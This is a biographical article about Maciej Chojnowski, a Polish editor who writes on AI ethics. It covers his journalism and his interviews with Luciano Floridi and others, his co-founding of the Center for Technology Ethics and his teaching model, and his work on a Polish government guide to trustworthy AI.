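# Maciej Chojnowski: from technology journalism to co-founding Poland's Center for Technology Ethics

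## Early career: open science, supercomputing and an AI news portal

Maciej Chojnowski is a Polish editor and writer on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He co-founded the Center for Technology Ethics (CET), a think tank at the Humanites Institute in Warsaw, and was its programme director in January 2025. Earlier, he promoted supercomputing and open science at the University of Warsaw and worked as an editor at a Polish news portal about AI.

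Technology ethics is the study and practice of deciding how people should design and use technology, beyond what the law requires. Trustworthy AI is the European Union's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, as a European Commission expert group explained in its 2019 guidelines. The EU adopted the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence, in 2024. Unlike the guidelines, the act is legally binding.

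### Supercomputing and open science at ICM

Most public information about Chojnowski's early jobs comes from one biographical note in *Jak używać sztucznej inteligencji zgodnie z wytycznymi Komisji Europejskiej w zakresie etyki?* (2025), a guide to applying the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. The guide is by Grupa Robocza ds. Sztucznej Inteligencji (GRAI), the expert working group on AI at Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Chojnowski edited it, so he probably wrote the note, or at least approved it. The note covers his early jobs in two sentences, without dates. No reliable public source describes his education or any earlier journalism.

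According to the note, Chojnowski promoted the development of high-performance computing in Poland while at ICM, the university's Interdisciplinary Centre for Mathematical and Computational Modelling. High-performance computing means splitting a calculation too large for an ordinary computer, such as a climate simulation, among many processors that work on it at once. Computing centres presumably want someone to promote it because researchers who have never used such a machine may not realise that their problem suits one. It is unclear whether he did this through articles, events or something else.

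At ICM he also co-created Otwarta Nauka ("Open Science"), a service that popularised open access, the idea that anyone should be able to read a scientific article or reuse the data behind it without paying. In *Open Science*, Jakub Szprot traces ICM's first open science projects, in mathematics and the natural sciences, to the end of the twentieth century. The work now belongs to a team that ICM's *Open Science Platform* page describes as a competence centre. The team builds infrastructure for sharing research results and helps institutions adopt openness policies.

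*Otwarta nauka* (2022), a set of slides by Platforma Otwartej Nauki from November of that year, lists the Otwarta Nauka service under "communication and promotion", next to the newsletter and social media accounts. It lists technical services, including a repository for research data, separately from this category and from training and consulting. So the service that Chojnowski helped to create was for telling people about open science, while other parts of the platform stored the articles and data. The service was still running in late 2022.

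### The portal sztucznainteligencja.org.pl

The biographical note seems to list Chojnowski's work from newest to oldest, and it puts ICM after the portal, so ICM probably came first. The portal's name is Polish for "artificial intelligence". Its publisher was the National Information Processing Institute (OPI PIB), a state research institute under the Ministry of Science and Higher Education. The institute also does its own work on machine learning and language processing.

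Chojnowski's note calls the portal the first non-commercial one on AI and digital technologies, presumably meaning the first in Poland. Sztuczna Inteligencja's *About US* page calls it "the first Polish non-commercial website about artificial intelligence". The website Polish Science, announcing the portal's launch, left out "non-commercial" and called it the first Polish website entirely about AI, automation and robotics. These descriptions come from an editor, the publisher and a launch notice, so they are weak evidence that the portal was the first. The claim that it was non-commercial is easier to accept, because a public institute ran it with the ministry's support.

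The launch date of Sztuczna Inteligencja is uncertain, but the portal was publishing by 21 August 2019, the date of a report on AI in Polish research in its *science* listing. The newest English item in its *Expert area* listing is from 4 December 2020, and the Polish edition may have run for longer.

Its editors promised new material every day: news, research findings, forecasts, national AI strategies and interviews with "AI visionaries and prophets". They also promised to consult the institute's specialists and university researchers about their texts. Sztuczna Inteligencja published popular science on a wide range of subjects. Its *Recommended* listing for March to June 2020 has nine pieces, including ones on surgical robots, a coronavirus vaccine, cancer genetics and the digitisation of the National Library's collection. Monika Redzisz wrote seven of them, and Chojnowski wrote one.

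Chojnowski interviewed Jarosław Protasiewicz, the director of OPI PIB, about what AI is for. Chojnowski was an editor whose work the institute published, so the interview is closer to in-house communication than to independent reporting.

According to the note, Chojnowski covered the ethics and law of AI at the portal, but his dated pieces from 2020 are more varied. Sztuczna Inteligencja's *Ideas* listing includes his July interview with the economist Jan Zygmuntowski, who argued that digital monopolists own both the "factories" where people produce data for them and the virtual space that everybody has to pass through. In October he interviewed two people from GovTech Polska about innovation, James Rogers of the London School of Economics about drones, and Robert Riener about bionics, which Riener thought was still far from matching a healthy body. Redzisz also covered ethics and law, interviewing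 Agata Foryciarz of Stanford about people's right to know when an algorithm has helped decide something about them, and Gabriela Bar about whether the law should treat an AI as a person.

That matters especially for "Czy grozi nam odwrót od etyki SI?" ("Are we facing a retreat from AI ethics?"), an article which argued that society cannot leave the ethics of AI to technology firms. Companies had begun to write their own codes, appoint ethics councils and pay for research centres, and the field had started to look like public relations or lobbying, a practice critics call "ethics washing". The article also argued that if people equate AI ethics with corporate self-regulation, they will stop trusting it as a field of research. *Kodeksy etyczne i standardy etyczne dotyczące sztucznej inteligencji* (2023) quotes the argument at length without naming an author. The subject fits Chojnowski's beat,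 but that is not enough evidence to attribute the article to him.

### The interview with Luciano Floridi

Chojnowski has the byline on a long interview with Luciano Floridi, then professor of philosophy and ethics of information at Oxford and director of its Digital Ethics Lab. The interview is undated, but Floridi says in it that five years have passed since his book *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), so it probably dates from 2019. Three of Chojnowski's questions draw on that book, and another draws on *The Onlife Manifesto*, which Floridi edited.

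He began by asking why the digital era needs a new philosophical framework. Floridi answered that digital technology changes the very things people inherited from modernity, such as personal identity, friendship, medical care and what remains of someone after death. The old concepts no longer fit, he said, and without better ones people cannot understand the change or decide where they want it to go.

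Chojnowski then turned to "infraethics", Floridi's short name for ethical infrastructure. Floridi said that ethics has concentrated on character (am I a good person?) and action (what should I do?), whereas infraethics is about the surrounding conditions that make the right action easier and the wrong one harder. He drew a comparison with economics, where business depends on roads, banks and courts that are not themselves businesses. Similarly, queuing for a bus has no ethical value in itself, but the habit makes it easier to behave fairly. Floridi also put much of privacy in this category. He thought that one part of privacy protects human dignity and belongs to ethics proper, while much of the rest is good because of what it makes possible.

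Floridi holds that "smart" machines handle symbols without understanding them, and that they succeed because people reshape the world around them, which he calls "enveloping". Marking out warehouse lanes for robot carts would be a simple example. Chojnowski next asked whether people would one day have to adapt to the machines, or already were. Floridi shared the worry. He dismissed stories of machines taking over as a distraction and pointed to a quieter loss of autonomy and responsibility. Without citing studies, he offered a thought experiment about someone born now who, by the age of 21, has had recommendations from automated systems every day of their life, and asked, "Then who has shaped what?"

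Chojnowski challenged Floridi, who had written that the real issue in education is what to teach, not how to teach it. He quoted Marshall McLuhan's line that the medium is the message, and asked whether some older forms of learning, such as reading books, deserve protection. Floridi conceded that the "how" matters. He explained the "what" by saying that schools teach too much information and too few "languages of information". He did not care whether a student knew every theorem in geometry, as long as the student had learnt how to prove one. He argued that somebody fluent in mathematics, music or an ancient language can keep up when the technology changes.

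The other disagreement was over a passage in *The Fourth Revolution* that treats artificial and engineered things as no less genuine than natural ones. Chojnowski suspected that this protects the human condition too weakly, citing sport as an example. Real sport trains mind and body, he argued, while e-sport mainly trains concentration and quick hands. Floridi answered that he still regarded humans as exceptional because they can both give and receive respect, while a dog, a tree or a phone can only receive it, in differing degrees. But he would not set any threshold below which respect stops, even for a sandy beach. His reply answers a charge of demoting humanity, but it does not really answer the question about sport, which was whether people lose something when the artificial version replaces the natural one.

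Finally, Chojnowski asked whether Floridi was still optimistic about the "technological gambit", the bet that digital technology will do more to solve the environmental crisis than its energy use does to worsen it. Floridi called it "the only game in town" and said that most people were playing it blindly and were still surprised, for example, by Bitcoin's electricity use.

Some of these ideas reappear in Chojnowski's later work, but the links are loose. Chojnowski (2024), *Etyka technologii w programie kształcenia akademickiego doby AI*, a lecture on teaching technology ethics at universities, has separate headings for what to teach and how, and starts from the premise that one must first settle what role AI plays in the world. Both features resemble the conversation with Floridi. Infraethics also resembles Ethics by Design, a method for building ethical requirements into an AI system from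 the start of development, which Chojnowski later took up at GRAI. Both try to arrange things in advance so that less depends on individual virtue. However, infraethics concerns the conditions in which people act, while Ethics by Design concerns how engineers build a product. Chojnowski's foreword to the GRAI guide mentions neither Floridi nor infraethics. He does teach Floridi's distinction between law and ethics, but it did not come up in the interview.

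### From reporting on AI to its ethics

Chojnowski does not explain in the note or the foreword why he came to specialise in ethics, but he asked about ethics in two more interviews while he was still at the portal.

One was with Przemysław Biecek, a professor at Warsaw University of Technology who works on explainable AI, methods for showing why a model reached a particular decision. Biecek said that anyone who builds a model accepts some errors in exchange for speed and automation. Far more errors are tolerable in choosing online adverts than in medicine or hiring. He thought people refused credit by a model need to know what they could change to get a different answer, for example whether holding fewer credit cards would help. He did not think they need to understand every component of the model.

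Chojnowski raised with Biecek an objection from Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, that a system asked to explain itself may produce a soothing story that has little to do with how it reached its decision. Biecek partly agreed, saying that developers who train a system to increase people's trust may well get one that inspires confidence but works badly. He proposed having the system present arguments for and against, so that a human has to choose. Chojnowski then suggested that explainable AI is part of a wider "responsible AI", which includes ethics, legal regulation, codes of conduct and public debate. Biecek agreed and added that AI is a tool like a hammer, and that only the person using it can be called ethical or unethical. In the 2024 lecture, Chojnowski also used a hammer to illustrate the "instrumental" view of technology, which he presented alongside rival views such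 as technological determinism.

The other interview, apparently from the second half of 2019, was with Krzysztof Krawiec, a computer scientist at Poznań University of Technology, and dealt mostly with Polish AI policy. Krawiec wanted short strategies that pick out a few important fields. He blamed small research grants for scattering Polish teams, and complained that his faculty could admit only five doctoral students that year, down from several dozen in earlier years. Chojnowski asked him whether ethical AI could give Europe an advantage in the race with the United States and China. Krawiec said it could certainly set Europe apart from heavily commercialised American AI and from Chinese AI with its human rights problems, but he gave no evidence that customers would pay for the difference. About five years later, Chojnowski made a stronger commercial claim in the foreword to the GRAI guide,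 writing that trustworthy products would let EU businesses gain a competitive advantage on the world market.

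## Founding the Center for Technology Ethics

Chojnowski was programme director of CET by late 2021. The centre's parent body, the Humanites Institute, is a non-governmental organisation that originally worked on a rather different subject.

### The Humanites Institute

Zofia Dzik, a former insurance executive, became president of the Humanites Foundation on 1 September 2010, according to her CV in PKO Bank Polski's *Zofia Dzik*. She was on the bank's supervisory board. Another of her CVs from the bank gives the foundation's full name as "Humanites – Sztuka Wychowania" ("the art of upbringing") and says its purpose is to support social change in Poland. Neither the name nor the stated purpose mentions technology. Dzik also directed an academy that trained leaders for schools.

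The organisation later added technology to its name, becoming the "Humanites Institute – Human & Technology". Women in Tech Summit's *Zofia Dzik*, a speaker profile for a June 2026 conference, describes the institute as a "think-and-do tank" that analyses trends and starts projects where technology meets human life. One project, "Two Hours for Family", is a campaign against loneliness that works through employers. According to the profile, several thousand employers in more than 50 countries take part. ABSL's *Zofia Dzik*, an apparently older profile from a Polish business association, gives the number of countries as 18. Both figures probably come from Dzik or the institute.

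Dzik (2021), in *Uczłowieczyć technologiczną rewolucję* ("Humanising the technological revolution"), argued that people assessing new technology usually overlook how it affects humans, both as individuals and as members of society, and how closely it is tied to other global problems. She blamed a habit of thinking only about the here and now, and wanted responsible leaders and everyone else to keep broadening their view.

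### Founders and council

CET's founding date is not public. The earliest dated report of the centre is the University of Lodz's article *Dr D. Kaczorowska-Spychalska is in the international council of CET*, from 22 March 2021. Much of the article describes CET's plans, so the centre was probably new. Chojnowski was still publishing interviews on the AI portal in October 2020, which suggests that he either moved to CET within a few months or did both jobs for a while.

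Dzik and Chojnowski are the only founders whose names are public. Dzik is described as a co-founder in her ABSL profile, as the founder in the European Economic Congress' *Education*, and as "founder and director" of CET in a CV from the shoe retailer CCC. Chojnowski called her a co-founder in an interview in late 2021, which is the most credible version because he is the other founder and it fits his own biographies. The same interview is the earliest dated source for his title of programme director. It is not known whether he had another title in the first months or how he and Dzik divided the work.

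Dzik chaired the Programme Council in 2021 and still chaired CET's council according to her 2026 profile. The University of Lodz reported that the council had over a dozen members from science, business, government and non-governmental institutions, including ethicists, economists, IT specialists and lawyers. The founders also wanted disabled people to have a voice on it, because innovations work better when disabled people help to develop them. The university described CET as international without explaining why, and named only two council members, Dzik and its own Dominika Kaczorowska-Spychalska. Robert Sroka, who later wrote part of the ministry guide that Chojnowski edited, was on the council by January 2025.

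Kaczorowska-Spychalska runs a centre for smart technologies at the university's Faculty of Management and studies how AI and connected devices change people's behaviour. She had also been one of the outside experts who helped the Ministry of Digital Affairs prepare the groundwork for Poland's AI strategy. Her documented work with Chojnowski consists of her seat on the council and the 2021 interview, which she conducted.

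### What CET set out to do and what it did

The founders told the University of Lodz that they wanted many groups of people to take part in designing technology, which they hoped would prevent digital exclusion, discrimination, surveillance and disinformation. They also planned to spread methods of designing technology in line with values, and to influence legislation. They wanted CET to become a hub for critical debate about where innovation should go, and thought the debate would help Polish companies compete abroad.

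CET's record is strongest on design methods. Chojnowski promoted Ethics by Design in the 2021 interview. On 15 October 2024 he gave his lecture on teaching technology ethics as CET's representative at a forum on quality in higher education. CET also has its own four-part model of AI governance, meaning the people, institutions, processes and tools used to manage AI. The January 2025 guide by Grupa Robocza ds. Sztucznej Inteligencji has a chapter on how to use Ethics by Design, but the guide is the ministry group's work, and CET took part through Chojnowski and Sroka. There is no public evidence that any of this changed how a company builds products.

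CET had access to government, but no public source traces a provision of Polish or EU law to the centre. Chojnowski was already a member of the AI working group at the Chancellery of the Prime Minister by late 2021, and the GRAI guide ends with recommendations for central government.

There is even less evidence on the other two aims. The council brought different professions together to discuss technology, but there is no public example of users and engineers designing a product together. Nor is there a documented CET project against exclusion, discrimination, surveillance or disinformation. Prevention is hard to prove, and workshops for managers may leave no public record, but an audit of a discriminatory system or a formal complaint about surveillance would normally leave one.

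### The 2021 interview on digital ethics

In *Digital ethics*, Chojnowski and Kaczorowska-Spychalska (2021) discussed whether digital ethics is a requirement or a passing fashion. The interview appeared in *Creative Vibes*, a quarterly from the Faculty of Management in Łódź. Kaczorowska-Spychalska was Chojnowski's colleague, as a member of CET's council, but she raised several standard objections with him.

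The biographical note printed with it gives more detail than the one from 2025, including his degree in Polish philology from the University of Warsaw. It also lists two events he helped organise, the conference Supercomputing Frontiers Europe 2018 and a series of programming hackathons called Wielkie Wyzwania Programistyczne. These were probably part of his work promoting supercomputing at ICM.

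Chojnowski called himself a "technorealist". He found techno-optimists irritating because they believe engineering can solve every human problem, and he thought sceptics often miss real benefits. He mainly opposed determinism, the view that technology develops along its own path whatever people do. He considered it a capitulation because accepting it in effect permits abuses.

He then asked why people who are outraged by data collection carry on as before. He thought habit was one reason, but that people also don't know what they should do, such as whether to leave social media altogether or just spend less time there. He also thought individual choices have a limited effect when whole societies live by rules that large technology companies have set. He regarded this as a political and economic problem.

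When Kaczorowska-Spychalska asked whether ethics is enough, Chojnowski said no. He used a scheme from Luciano Floridi, whom he had interviewed for the portal, in which regulation determines what is legal and ethics guides how technology should develop. Governance, the day-to-day management of technology, must comply with the law and is also open to moral criticism. Chojnowski thought ethics could be effective only if regulation and governance were in place.

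This shaped his answer on self-regulation. He acknowledged that many people see it as a ploy to delay real laws, and said it needs law behind it. He liked the EU's draft AI law, which banned the riskiest practices and, as he read it, left businesses in each sector to work out detailed safeguards for the rest. Citing a book by Sroka, he suggested certificates and industry courts that include people from outside the industry. A firm that broke the rules would then answer to its own industry body, which could punish or expel it. He warned that without such a system, only top-down regulation would be left, which is rigid and always late. He admitted that the scheme would have to be very well organised, but gave no example of an AI industry body expelling a profitable member, which is the part of the proposal that most needs one.

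Chojnowski thought high standards were more likely to stimulate innovation than to slow it down. The idea behind trustworthy AI, he explained, is that ethical products will become the norm, and firms that started early will then be ahead, unless bigger rivals have already bought them up. He said this depended on demand for such products, which he wanted Polish and EU lawmakers to help create. Foreign companies would then have to adapt as well. But if the law holds everybody to the same standard, European firms keep only a head start. Its value depends on how quickly their competitors catch up, and Chojnowski did not say how long he expected the lead to last.

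He did not fully trust the state either. He pointed to business lobbying, to people who move between government and industry, and to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had criticised the results of the EU's expert group on AI although he was a member of it. Chojnowski's remedy was public pressure. He said citizens have to expect change and also change their own habits, or they are like people who protest against Mark Zuckerberg by posting on Facebook. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier point that individual choices cannot fix a political problem. The two points are consistent only if changed habits lead to votes or lost customers, and he had just observed that most people do not change their habits.

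CET planned to concentrate on decision-makers in large organisations. The idea was that if more managers understood the ethics of technology, demand for better products would grow inside companies, without waiting for millions of users to ask for them. Chojnowski said it was no accident that the centre had started at Humanites, where Dzik had spent a decade working on leadership and technology. Dzik also sat on company boards, so she was well placed to reach these managers. The plan's weakness is that managers who understand the problem still answer to shareholders. Chojnowski hoped that firms would write ethics into their "business DNA" and not leave it to the PR department, but when asked whether companies saw any sense in Ethics by Design, he said it was too early to tell. The EU's guidelines were still recent, and practical methods were just appearing.

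### The 2026 charter and Chojnowski's current role

At its conference in Warsaw on 3 December 2026, the Humanites Institute launched a charter of human rights for the age of AI, with ten points. According to Warsaw Business Journal's *Charter of Human Rights in the age of AI* (2026), the charter seeks to protect people's privacy, dignity and autonomy, and anyone who turns down AI should still be able to study, work and use services. It rejects AI built to make users emotionally dependent on it, to take the place of their relationships with other people, or to make it hard to tell a machine from a person. It also asks for extra safeguards for vulnerable people, and wants any decision about shutting down a dangerous system to be under democratic control.

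Konkel (2026), in *Nie chcę rozmawiać z botem. Czy jeszcze mam wybór?* ("I don't want to talk to a bot. Do I still have a choice?"), reported a good argument by Jan Szuster for the right to refuse. Szuster, an engineer who created a system that helps blind people find their way in public places, pointed out that a customer may be free to turn down the chatbot, but that freedom is an illusion if it means being 42nd in the queue for a human. He also worried that more and more official business is impossible without the internet. In 2021 CET's founders had wanted to prevent digital exclusion, which usually means that people lack access to technology. Szuster was describing people who lose out because they do not want to use it.

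His example also shows that applying the words "without exclusion" would require someone to decide how long a wait amounts to exclusion, and who pays for the extra staff. A charter from a non-governmental institute cannot settle either question, since it binds nobody unless lawmakers or companies adopt it. Piotr Sankowski, director of the Polish AI research centre IDEAS, argued in a message to the conference that Europe cannot enforce human rights in AI unless it has technical control over the systems, the Warsaw Business Journal reported. Dzik sits on the scientific council of IDEAS.

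It is unclear whether Chojnowski had any part in the charter. A photo caption in Konkel's article names ten participants, including the head of a commission on AI development and safety, a Himalayan climber and a priest, but not Chojnowski. The Warsaw Business Journal mentions neither him nor CET. He could still have attended or helped draft the charter.

The caption also names Zofia Wilk, a business strategist, as the institute's president. Dzik had held that post for many years, but her June 2026 profile lists her as the institute's founder and not as its president. The two women share a first name, but no public source identifies them as the same person, and the institute may have changed presidents. Dzik's profile indicates that CET still existed in mid-2026. The latest dated evidence about Chojnowski is the January 2025 biography, so it is unconfirmed whether he was still programme director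 in December 2026.

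## His book and his teaching on technology ethics

Chojnowski wrote *Etyka sztucznej inteligencji. Wprowadzenie* ("The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: An Introduction"). His biography in the January 2025 guide by Grupa Robocza ds. Sztucznej Inteligencji describes it as the first popular-science synthesis in Polish on the responsible development of AI. He probably wrote that description himself, and the claim is fairly narrow, since an earlier scholarly monograph or translation would not make it false.

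That sentence is the only public information about the book. Its publisher, date, contents and main argument are unknown, as is whether anyone reviewed it. He had presumably finished it by January 2025.

The slides for his October 2024 lecture on teaching technology ethics provide a much better record of his views from about that time, but they are terse and leave some of the reasoning to be inferred.

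### Four views of technology

Chojnowski began by asking why universities should teach the subject. He thought the answer depends on AI's role in the world, and took four possible views of that role from Steven Umbrello's book *Technology Ethics*.

In the instrumental view, technology is a neutral tool. In the deterministic view, which he had already rejected in 2021, technology shapes how societies behave and people have no influence over it. In the constructivist view, which is nearly the opposite, social forces produce technology, so people should focus on those forces and not on the AI tools. In the interactionist view, technology is a system, or a kind of social infrastructure. This view draws on the instrumental and constructivist views, rejects determinism and stresses responsible design.

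Chojnowski adopted the interactionist view because it lets him identify several kinds of AI problem. He didn't argue against the other three views in detail, but each would reduce the role of a course in technology ethics. Only users would need the course if AI were a neutral tool, and nobody would need it if determinism were true, because knowing better would change nothing. A strict constructivist would teach economics and politics and say little about programming.

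A recruitment system might favour men because it learnt from a company's past hiring. The company's history explains the bias, but a developer also chose the training data and could have tested the result. Once the system is running, it affects who gets hired, and therefore the data for the next system. An interactionist can take all of this into account. The drawback is that "technology and society influence each other" is hard to disagree with, and doesn't help the company decide what to fix first. Interactionists also can't fully accept the instrumental view, because if tools were neutral, responsible design would make little difference.

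Zofia Dzik sounded like an instrumentalist in 2021, when the University of Lodz quoted her as saying that technology is "neither good nor bad" and that people give it an ethical tag through the purposes they use it for. Taken literally, this conflicts with Chojnowski's view. The recruitment system is unfair before anyone switches it on, even if the company bought it for a good purpose. In a December 2021 essay, Dzik wrote that technology is neither good nor bad until people deploy it, but this still conflicts with his view because design comes before deployment.

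In practice they were much closer. CET aimed to involve many groups in design, which would be an odd priority if only use mattered. In her essay, she worried that people were letting apps manage their lives, down to what they eat and even whom they befriend. Apps with that much influence are not neutral tools. The essay is also somewhat deterministic, since she called talk of slowing or stopping the technological revolution naive. But she and Chojnowski both wanted people to choose its direction. Her remark is probably best read as a slogan about responsibility, although it is a poor summary of what CET was for.

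### Kinds of AI problem and the limits of law

Chojnowski sorted AI's problems into three classes, based on the work of Bernd Stahl, who researches computing ethics. One class comes from machine learning itself and includes discrimination caused by biased algorithms, the difficulty of checking what a deep learning system has done, and the loss of privacy when someone combines data that seem harmless separately.

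Another class of problems comes from living in a digital world. Here he listed a declining sense of agency, unemployment, surveillance and manipulation, the concentration of power and capital in monopolies, "digital colonisation", the growing carbon footprint of AI infrastructure and damage to democracy. Better code would not solve most of these, because even a perfectly accurate and unbiased system could put people out of work or strengthen a monopoly.

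The remaining class is metaphysical and concerns the status of AI and human nature. It covers the use of technology to enhance people, the legal and philosophical status of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work), and the risk that somebody creates a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. The word "metaphysical" suits the question of what such a system would be better than it suits the risk, because whether people could control a superintelligence is largely a matter of engineering and politics. The label could also mislead a university into leaving the subject to its philosophers.

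To explain why law isn't enough, Chojnowski used Luciano Floridi's scheme, as he had in 2021, in which law sets the limits and ethics suggests how to make a better world. He called technology ethics a moral compass for the direction of development. In the ministry group's guide, the lawyer Alicja Kaszuba uses the same scheme and adds that ethics should continue after a system's launch, when people have data about its effects that the designers lacked. The compass image makes ethics sound more settled than it is, because people disagree about what a better world would be.

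### The four-part model of AI governance

CET's model of AI governance has four dimensions. Chojnowski used it to work out who needs to know about technology ethics.

| Dimension | What it involves | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Institutionalisation | Setting rules at the international, national, sector or organisational level, through laws such as the AI Act or voluntary codes | Governments, regulators, supervisory bodies, industry associations, boards and managers |
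| Operationalisation and contextualisation | Meeting the requirements of trustworthy AI in a particular project, using methods such as Ethics by Design or international technical standards | AI project managers, programmers, suppliers, boards and all employees who use AI |
| Integration | Connecting this work with other efforts, for example on cybersecurity or the wellbeing of people and nature | Governments, regulators, industry organisations, boards and managers |
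| Internalisation | Moving from a purely formal view of procedures to actually holding the declared values | The whole organisation, especially its leaders |

An invented example may make this clearer. Suppose that a Polish university buys software to rank applicants for a popular master's programme.

Institutionalisation starts outside the university, with the AI Act, which sets duties for systems according to their risk. The university would first have to find out which duties apply to admissions software. It could then add its own rule, for instance that the software may rank applications but only a person may reject one.

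The admissions team and the supplier are responsible for operationalisation. Software trained on earlier admissions might rank people from small-town schools lower because the university used to admit few of them. The team could test for this on old applications before signing the contract. It should also ask what the software is predicting. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, points out that deploying hiring software amounts to claiming that hiring is a classification problem, and that anything the software's measure of success leaves out gets lost. Software that predicts first-year grades would similarly ignore whatever else makes a good student. Kaszuba recommends an impact assessment at the design stage, regular audits during use and a way to appeal against an AI system's decisions. Appeals matter most to applicants affected by problems that the tests missed.

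Integration would bring in the university's security and data protection staff, whose aims can conflict with the admissions team's. To check whether the software treats disabled applicants fairly, an auditor may need to know who is disabled, while a data protection officer may want the university to hold as little medical information as possible. It is better to settle this before the admissions season starts.

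Internalisation is the hardest dimension to check. Suppose employees who overrule the ranking have to write a justification, while those who accept it don't. With 400 files and a week left, most employees will accept it. The university would then be following its rule on paper while the software in effect made the decisions. Its leaders could require a justification either way and allow more time. They would also have to be willing to switch the software off after a bad audit, even after paying for it.

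The model is a useful checklist, but it is weaker at assigning responsibility. Managers have a part in all four dimensions, so it is unclear who is responsible for a failure. Chojnowski's lists also leave out the people an AI system makes decisions about, such as the applicants, unless they work for the organisation using it. That is surprising, given CET's aim of wide participation.

### What he wants students to learn

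Chojnowski concluded that technology ethics concerns at least philosophy, computer science, law, management and the sciences that use AI in research. He wanted lecturers and researchers, as well as students, to learn it through courses suited to their field and level.

Students should know the main ethical theories and be able to argue in ethical terms. They should also learn to notice who has a stake in a technology and where values conflict, and to address such problems while designing it. He also wanted programmers to treat virtues as "skills" and stop thinking of ethics as a formality. He quoted Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz, who said that students can learn to ask whether they should build a technology as well as whether they can.

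He insisted that no single part of this is enough. In his view, theory alone is too abstract, and codes alone lead to formalism. He considered moral sensitivity without theory or codes to be ignorance, and someone who can recognise a problem but can't solve it at work to be incompetent. He also wanted courses to include political philosophy, because many of the problems involve institutions and whole societies. The programme is demanding, and the slides don't include an estimate of the hours it would take.

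His model was Embedded EthiCS, the Harvard programme that Grosz helped to create. Harvard puts short ethics modules into ordinary computer science courses instead of teaching ethics in a separate course. Grosz and her colleagues explain in *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) that they wanted to "habituate" students to thinking ethically, which a one-off course does not do. Computer science staff write the modules with doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows in philosophy.

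According to Dougherty, by the end of 2023 the programme had reached every major area of undergraduate computer science except the theory of computation. Dougherty proposes modules for that area too. One would follow the proof of Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, any non-trivial question about what the program does. The lecturer would ask which products on the market are advertised as doing something the theorem rules out. The discussion could take 15 minutes, and students would need to understand the theorem to take part.

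Chojnowski named six obstacles to teaching technology ethics:

- people do not see the problem, or nobody encourages them to deal with it
- staff lack interdisciplinary skills or are unwilling to work together
- disciplines think about and solve problems in different ways
- there are too few teachers
- the institution gives no support
- ethics does not count towards grades

The shortage of teachers may be the most serious obstacle for his model. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) cites research by Shapiro and colleagues which found that modules are hard to scale across many courses. Harvard can draw on its own young philosophers, but a technical university may have no philosophy department. A single ethics course, by contrast, needs only one teacher. Dougherty adds that lecturers often object that their syllabuses are already full, a point Chojnowski left out. It is not known whether any Polish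 university changed its teaching because of the lecture.

### Whether such teaching works

Most of the evidence comes from students' own reports. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier studies. In Harvard's pilot, 85% of students agreed that the ethics session had increased their interest in the moral issues it covered. Horton and colleagues found in 2022 that after a module, first-year students reported more interest in ethics and more confidence in dealing with ethical problems. Their follow-up a year later found that extra modules in the same semester did not raise confidence further. Scores fell between semesters, and a new module brought them back up. This supports the repetition that Chojnowski admired in the Harvard programme reasonably well, as long as the modules are spread over several semesters.

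*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), a survey study, found that students who had taken computing ethics scored higher on belief in their own effectiveness but also, less encouragingly, on techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can fix social problems. Chojnowski had criticised that belief in 2021. The finding is a correlation, so the teaching may not have caused the higher scores, and the teaching ranged from full courses to brief sessions on professionalism. Still, a module that presents bias as a bug to fix could plausibly encourage techno-solutionism.

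Abdalla and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour. They surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about looking for a job. All came from institutions that taught some AI ethics. Most ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues. Many of those who had applied to companies whose activities conflicted with their stated concerns said they did so because they needed the money or because unethical employers were impossible to avoid.

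The study had no comparison group without ethics teaching, so it can't show that the teaching failed; the students might have cared even less without it. Job choice is also an imperfect test of Chojnowski's aims, which are mostly about design. A graduate could join a company with a bad record and still build careful systems there. A better test would compare the systems built by students who took such modules with those built by students who didn't. Abdalla and colleagues note that only a few studies have observed students using what they learnt about ethics in real situations.

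## Advising the Polish government on ethical AI

Chojnowski advised the government mainly through GRAI, the working group that produced the January 2025 guide to the EU's ethics guidelines. He also belonged to a committee that works on technical standards for AI.

### How GRAI works

GRAI started in 2020 to help carry out that year's national AI policy. It was first part of the Chancellery of the Prime Minister, where its members drafted recommendations on creating good conditions for AI in companies and the public sector, as Fundacja Moje Państwo's *GRAI* explains. It later moved to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The group has 350 experts in 14 subgroups, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

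Joining GRAI seems fairly easy. Experts fill in an application form and the group accepts them into particular sections, according to Wrocław University of Science and Technology's *Anna Lamek member of the Artificial Intelligence Working Group (GRAI)*. When GRAI resumed work in February 2024, the ministry used its news page, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Aktualności*, to invite anyone interested to the meeting, in person or online. Members work without pay. Membership alone is therefore weak evidence of influence, and the fact that Chojnowski ran a project there is better evidence of his standing.

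The OECD lists GRAI as a non-binding initiative, so the government can ignore its papers. But the group can influence policy through its work on updating the national AI strategy. In November 2024, experts invited by a deputy minister met to support that work, as Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Aktualności* reported.

### Who wrote the guide

Chojnowski chaired the project in the ethics and law subgroup of GRAI (Grupa Robocza ds. Sztucznej Inteligencji), edited the guide, and wrote the foreword and two of its nine chapters. GRAI lists five other authors: Ewelina Bogiel, Iwona Karkliniewska, Alicja Kaszuba, Robert Sroka and Marzena Tyl. Bogiel, Kaszuba and Tyl are lawyers who specialise in compliance. Karkliniewska studies innovation, and Sroka studies business ethics. Anna Kowalska signed the chapter on Ethics by Design but is missing from the list of authors, presumably by mistake.

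Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji helped organise the work and announced the guide in its *Aktualności* on 31 January 2025. A government IT centre did the proofreading and layout. According to its disclaimer, the guide gives the authors' opinions, not the government's position, and GRAI's experts alone are responsible for it.

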